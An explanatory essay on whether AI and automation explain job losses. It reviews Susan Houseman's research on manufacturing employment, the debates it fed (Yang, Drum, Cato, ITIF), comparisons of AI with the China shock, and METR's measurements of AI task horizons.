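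The computer-controlled machine tools might also have failed the test. If total employment had fallen by 12%, as production employment did, a 7% rise in productivity would mean that output fell by about 6%. Total employment probably fell less, because the same industries hired more college graduates.

AI can even produce the same pattern as imports. If companies use a chatbot instead of paying a translation agency, the agency loses both sales and staff. In the statistics, this would look the same as losing customers to a foreign competitor.

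### Employment in AI-exposed jobs

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns employment rather than output. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no evidence that Americans were changing occupations unusually fast or that people from AI-exposed jobs were staying unemployed for longer. The lab's director, Martha Gimbel, expects a large disruption to show up in both measures. She attributes weak hiring to policy uncertainty, past interest rate increases and the aftermath of the pandemic hiring surge. Measures of the whole workforce would still miss small groups whose prospects had worsened.

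*What is really happening to jobs?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research in July 2026, compared unemployment across occupations with different exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment had risen 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were the main reason for rising unemployment, the increase should have been larger among the most exposed workers. But surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job do not appear in either group.

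Employment at companies grew 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, according to one study SIEPR reviewed. That is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, since growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI. A large Danish study found that AI had changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings.

The evidence for displacement is strongest for young workers. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of early-career software developers and customer service representatives had dropped since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment of older people in the same occupations was stable or growing.

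*Looking for the Ladder*, a January 2026 paper by two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, disputed the timing. SIEPR reports that they and a separate research team found that hiring in exposed occupations began to decline before ChatGPT appeared. The decline came after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. Brynjolfsson's team responded in February with an analysis that accounted for more of the rival explanations, and found that the drop in entry-level employment did not become notable until 2024.

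Given the new analysis, the early part of the drop is poor evidence about AI, and SIEPR adds that the AI models available in 2022 could do little. By 2024 the models were much better and more companies used them, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline. The interest rate increases that began in 2022 are a less obvious cause of a drop that became notable only two years later, although borrowing was still expensive then.

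The age gap does not prove that AI was responsible either. When companies stop hiring for any reason, first-time job seekers suffer most, while older employees keep their jobs. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers because they learn more slowly away from colleagues. SIEPR cites new evidence that hiring in occupations suited to remote work shifted toward experienced people after the pandemic.

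Offshoring could also have reduced entry-level hiring. Its effect is particularly hard to distinguish from AI's because companies can use either one to replace workers who do office work on a computer.

### Why companies' explanations are unreliable

Employers rarely blame AI for job cuts. In the first 11 months of 2025, they attributed about 55,000 US job cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the cuts they announced, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Rogelberg cites.

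Even the 55,000 may be too high. Oxford Economics doubted on productivity grounds that AI was replacing many workers, and it suspects that some companies are trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Gimbel points out that a chief executive who talks about AI seems to be preparing for the future, whereas admitting to having hired too many people looks incompetent. Companies also cut staff to free up money for AI investment, according to SIEPR, and in that case AI is a reason for the layoffs even though it has not taken over the work.

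Companies also have reasons to understate AI's role in layoffs. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans feared that AI would put people out of work permanently, so a company that blames AI for job cuts risks angering its employees and customers. When Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, it blamed bureaucracy, although it was also expanding its AI development. That explanation could be true, but outsiders can't confirm it from the announcement.

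A company that uses AI to avoid hiring has no layoffs to explain. Human resources executives say AI's effects are more visible in unfilled positions and merged roles than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. A tally of announced cuts would miss these jobs even if every company were honest about the reasons for its cuts.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because companies can answer without trying to impress investors. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of companies reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Those figures count companies, not jobs, so cuts at a few large employers could outweigh gains at many small ones.

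## How writers on AI and jobs have used and disputed Houseman's work

Houseman does not appear to have made any forecast about AI, so writers who apply her work to it are making their own arguments. She has said little about future technology. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Don't blame the robots!* reproduces an interview she gave to the economist Jared Bernstein during the 2016 election campaign. In it, she expected globalization and technological change to keep closing factories, and she recommended income support and retraining for the workers. She also said automation had played a part in earlier job losses. Labor-saving machines had spread through the whole economy, she explained, but in most of manufacturing this coincided with output that barely grew.

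Houseman's 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs* examined the same past losses. The Upjohn Institute's *Susan Houseman pens piece on the decline in U.S. manufacturing employment* (2018) quotes her conclusion that the evidence did not show that automation was "the main cause of the sudden decline" after 2000. She repeated the argument about computers in a podcast for the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop, but did not extend it to AI. She came closer to a forecast in her 2018 paper, where she noted that robots could do much more harm to employment later, although companies had so far installed few of them.

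In *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025), a report from Houseman's Upjohn Institute, Erik Vasilauskas and Mike Horrigan report that the jobs most exposed to AI are in white-collar fields such as analysis and engineering, and that many of these occupations are expected to grow.

### The dispute over Andrew Yang's claims

Houseman's work became part of the argument about future automation mainly through Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. He warned of mass job losses and proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month. In a debate on October 15, 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren answered that "the principal reason" for the losses so far was bad trade policy. According to the Upjohn Institute, her jobs plan had drawn on Houseman's research.

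The Associated Press then sided with Yang in a fact check. The Hill's *Warren, Yang fight over automation divides experts* reports that the fact check relied on the Ball State study and its figure of 88%. The economist Melissa Kearney, who had reviewed the causes of falling employment with Katharine Abraham, said the fact check "strikes me as incorrect", according to the Maryland Population Research Center's *Melissa Kearney and Katharine Abraham's paper featured in The Hill*.

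Two journalists used Houseman's work to argue against Yang. Jordan Weissmann cited her at length in *Slate* to show that economists had no consensus that automation was to blame for past job losses. Alexia Fernández Campbell cited Houseman's paper in a *Vox* article on forecasts, arguing that nobody knows how many jobs automation will eliminate. Fernández Campbell's conclusion fits the evidence well, because doubt about what caused past losses is a reason to be less confident in predictions, not to predict that jobs are safe.

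Yang stood by the 88% figure in *Yes, robots are stealing your jobs* (2019) and extended the warning to bookkeepers, call center employees, lawyers and doctors. He also cited a 2016 estimate by the White House Council of Economic Advisers that machines could take over substantial parts of the work in 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour. Houseman's research undermines the 88% figure, which Yang offered as proof that automation had already destroyed jobs on a huge scale, but it has no bearing on the 83% figure, which is an estimate of what machines could do.

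Some of Yang's other critics used an argument that Houseman's work also undermines. Baker (2019), in *Making Andrew Yang Smarter*, wrote that economists already measure how fast automation eliminates jobs through productivity growth, which had been unusually slow for fourteen years. Matthew Yglesias made a similar point in *Vox*. Oxford Economics later applied the same test to AI, but the test can rule out only very large changes.

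*US Trade Deficits and Blue Collar Jobs*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, criticized the *New York Times* columnist Paul Krugman, another of Yang's opponents, for combining a productivity slowdown after 2008 with job losses that began in 2000. The later slowdown cannot show that automation was harmless in the years when factories cut the most jobs.

### Objections to her reading of the statistics

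Kevin Drum examined the factory job losses of the 2000s in Mother Jones' *Did Manufacturing Collapse In the Aughts?*. He thought Houseman's chart of factory output without computers showed fairly constant growth from 1947 until the 2008–2009 recession, so it did little to explain the job losses. He also looked at Federal Reserve data that exclude computers. Output grew about a third more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1990s, while productivity grew about 75% faster. He attributed the slower output growth to China and the faster productivity growth to automation, and guessed that automation deserved about 60% of the blame.

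He could have arrived at that split through a calculation like this one, which uses invented growth rates. If output growth falls from 3% to 2% a year and productivity growth rises from 2% to 3.5%, employment goes from growing 1% a year to shrinking 1.5%. Productivity accounts for 1.5 points of that 2.5-point change, or 60%.

Drum misjudged the long trend. Houseman reports that manufacturing output excluding computers grew 94% as fast as private-sector output from 1947 to 1979, and only 45% as fast from 1979 to 2000. But he was right about the 2000s. In her own decomposition, she attributes an even larger part to productivity than he did, about 75% from 2000 to 2007, although she compared factories with the rest of the private sector rather than with their own record in the 1990s.

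Neither of Drum's labels follows from the data, since imports can also raise productivity, as in the furniture industry, and weak domestic demand can also slow output. His 60% is therefore productivity's share, and automation's could be much smaller.

The Cato Institute, which favors free trade, attacked Houseman's argument in responding to Helen Andrews, a writer for *The American Conservative* who had relied on it. Andrews wrote that American factories had been "making less stuff". Cato replied with Houseman's own figure from the 2016 interview that output excluding computers was still about 8% higher than in 1997, while factory employment had fallen from roughly 17 million to 12 million.

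Andrews was wrong about that period. But growth of 8% over 18 years is less than half a percent a year, and Houseman pointed out to Bernstein that the population had grown about 18%, so output per resident fell by about 8%. She took it as obvious that Americans were not buying fewer things and concluded that imports had filled the gap. Cato's explanation, which could be true alongside hers, is that people now spend more of their money on services such as travel and restaurant meals.

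Cato also asked why, if Houseman may leave out computers, she should not leave out tobacco, whose inflation-adjusted value added fell nearly 73% from 1997 to 2018 as smoking declined, or paper, which fell 36%. She excluded computers because better machines counted as more output, and that reason does not apply to tobacco. When people smoke less, factories make fewer cigarettes and need fewer workers, so tobacco belongs in the total. But by her reasoning, cars and other products with large quality adjustments also deserve scrutiny.

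Cato's example of steel is harder to answer. From 1980 to 2017, steel employment fell from 399,000 to 83,000 while production rose 8%, so output per worker grew about fivefold. Imports alone could not have caused that growth. An accurate history of factory job losses has to include both steel and furniture, which is a reason to distrust any single percentage for manufacturing as a whole.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes new technology, argues in *Don’t Worry About Manufacturing Jobs. Worry About Manufacturing Productivity* that factories have automated too little. Manufacturing productivity rose just 1% between 2008 and 2024, compared with 28% in nonfarm business as a whole. ITIF accepts that official figures overstated computer output but doubts that this explains the stagnation, because productivity also fell among makers of nondurable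 goods, which do not include computers.

Houseman suggested in 2016 that the move of computer production to Asia was probably already slowing measured productivity growth. That would not explain the slide in nondurables, so ITIF's question about the years since 2011 is still unanswered, but it does not contradict her account of the years before 2011. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, told Modern Machine Shop that foreign competition and offshoring were largely responsible for the decline that began around 2000.

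The comparison with Germany supports ITIF's view that automation can protect factory jobs. Scott Smith, a machining researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said on the same podcast that German factories are much more automated than American ones, yet Germany did not lose a third of its factory jobs. Houseman cites government research that found German factory jobs fell by almost 9% from 1998 to 2014, while the country's working-age population shrank by 4.8%. Factories that automate can win orders from foreign rivals, but if all the companies in an industry adopt the same AI tools, none gains such an advantage over its domestic competitors.

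### AI and the China shock

Many writers now compare AI with the loss of factory jobs without mentioning Houseman. They usually start from the China shock, economists' name for the damage from Chinese imports. Rogelberg (2026), in *'The gains will be substantial'*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees the resemblance as good news. Others draw a warning from it. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, said the government's promise to retrain manufacturing workers after the NAFTA trade agreement "didn't work" (Fortune, 2026).

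In June 2026, Adam Ozimek, Jason Harrison and Nathan Goldschlag published the most detailed comparison of AI with Chinese import competition, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*. They argue that AI is likely to do less lasting damage than Chinese imports did. They identified the 5% of American workers, about 6 million people, whose industries faced the largest increases in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. Most of these workers had no education beyond high school. For AI, they used a 2024 study that estimated which tasks AI could help people finish in half the time or less. The share of workers who count as highly exposed ranges from less than 1% to 27%, depending on how many of a worker's tasks must meet that test. Most of that 27% have a bachelor's degree.

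Education and pay affected who recovered. Over 16 years, low-wage workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports lost 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings compared with similar workers elsewhere, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

AI exposure is also less geographically concentrated than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten local labor markets most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have 1.2 times the average. Ozimek notes in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026) that Raleigh and San Jose were among the places hit hardest by Chinese imports but did well anyway, because they had many educated residents who could start businesses or move into other industries.

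Houseman's account would change this comparison in two ways, first by widening the group counted as harmed by trade. Ozimek and his coauthors treat everyone outside manufacturing as unexposed, although they acknowledge that some of the lost jobs were at suppliers and customers. The Upjohn Institute's *Manufacturing (and its workers) not doing “great”* says that about half of the workers needed to produce manufactured goods are employed outside the sector. Houseman also found that the losses after 2000 affected every manufacturing industry, and she counts offshoring and weak exports as part of globalization, along with Chinese imports. If she is right, the 5% are only some of the people trade harmed, and their recovery may not be typical.

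The second change concerns which precedent applies. American factories cut nearly 5 million jobs between 2000 and 2016, and the Economic Innovation Group attributes 1 to 2 million of those losses to the China shock. If automation caused most of the rest, they are a much closer precedent for AI, because a technology raised output per worker and many of the workers it displaced did not find good work. If Houseman is right about trade, that precedent is much weaker. The optimistic comparison is therefore stronger if her diagnosis is correct, but it includes no argument for that diagnosis.

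Her diagnosis also suggests that job losses from AI could differ from those in manufacturing in their effect on production. A town that loses its factory to imports loses supplier contracts as well as wages, whereas AI could cut jobs without reducing output. Ozimek and his coauthors expect any large job losses from AI to come with rapid growth, which would create demand for other workers. They add that the Federal Reserve could respond more effectively to a nationwide loss of jobs than to losses concentrated in a few towns.

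Ozimek and his coauthors' case is weakest where it relies on education to protect workers. College graduates coped with earlier shocks partly by moving into industries the shocks had not reached. If AI can do much of the work in many professions at once, a laid-off analyst may find that related occupations are shrinking too. Ozimek and his coauthors accept that a sudden loss of work across most exposed occupations would make comparisons with the China shock "pointless".

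Knowing the cause of a job loss is essential for forecasting but matters less for deciding how to help. Houseman recommended assistance for displaced workers whether trade or technology was responsible, and Ozimek argues that the safety net should not distinguish between a job lost to a robot and one lost to imports.

### From a mistaken history to a forecast

Evidence that people wrongly blamed automation for past job losses does not show that AI will spare jobs. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, made a version of this objection within days of the Yang debate. Krugman had pointed out that automation was nothing new and that workers did well in the late 1940s, when automation was rapid. Brookings' *Automation isn’t the only trend affecting workers* (2019) replied that those workers had stronger unions and the G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' training. It argued that automation would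 go on displacing people and that the country had become worse at helping them.

The objection is stronger for AI than for robots, because AI can do far more kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

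The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would turn 27 hours into about 62, or into about 12, which is still more than a day's work.

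Models do worse when the work requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Many office jobs combine checkable tasks with this kind of judgment, so a model could do most of an employee's tasks without being able to replace them.

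Skeptics can also reply that a machine displaces nobody until a company buys it and reorganizes the work around it. ITIF calculates that in 2022 American manufacturers had adopted only 73% as many robots as their wage levels would predict, while Chinese manufacturers had adopted 12 times as many as theirs would. The same technology was available in both countries, so what robots could do was a poor guide to how many a country would use.

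The Economic Innovation Group argues that replacing millions of workers with AI would require far more data centers, which take time to build and already face political opposition. Prices of information-processing equipment are also rising at their fastest pace since 1959.

But companies may adopt AI much faster than they adopted robots. A factory has to buy each robot and redesign part of its production line, while an office can rent an AI agent that works on the computers it already has. Ozimek and his coauthors concede that replacing someone who works on a laptop could be as simple as installing the software. The slow spread of robots is therefore weak evidence that AI will spread slowly.
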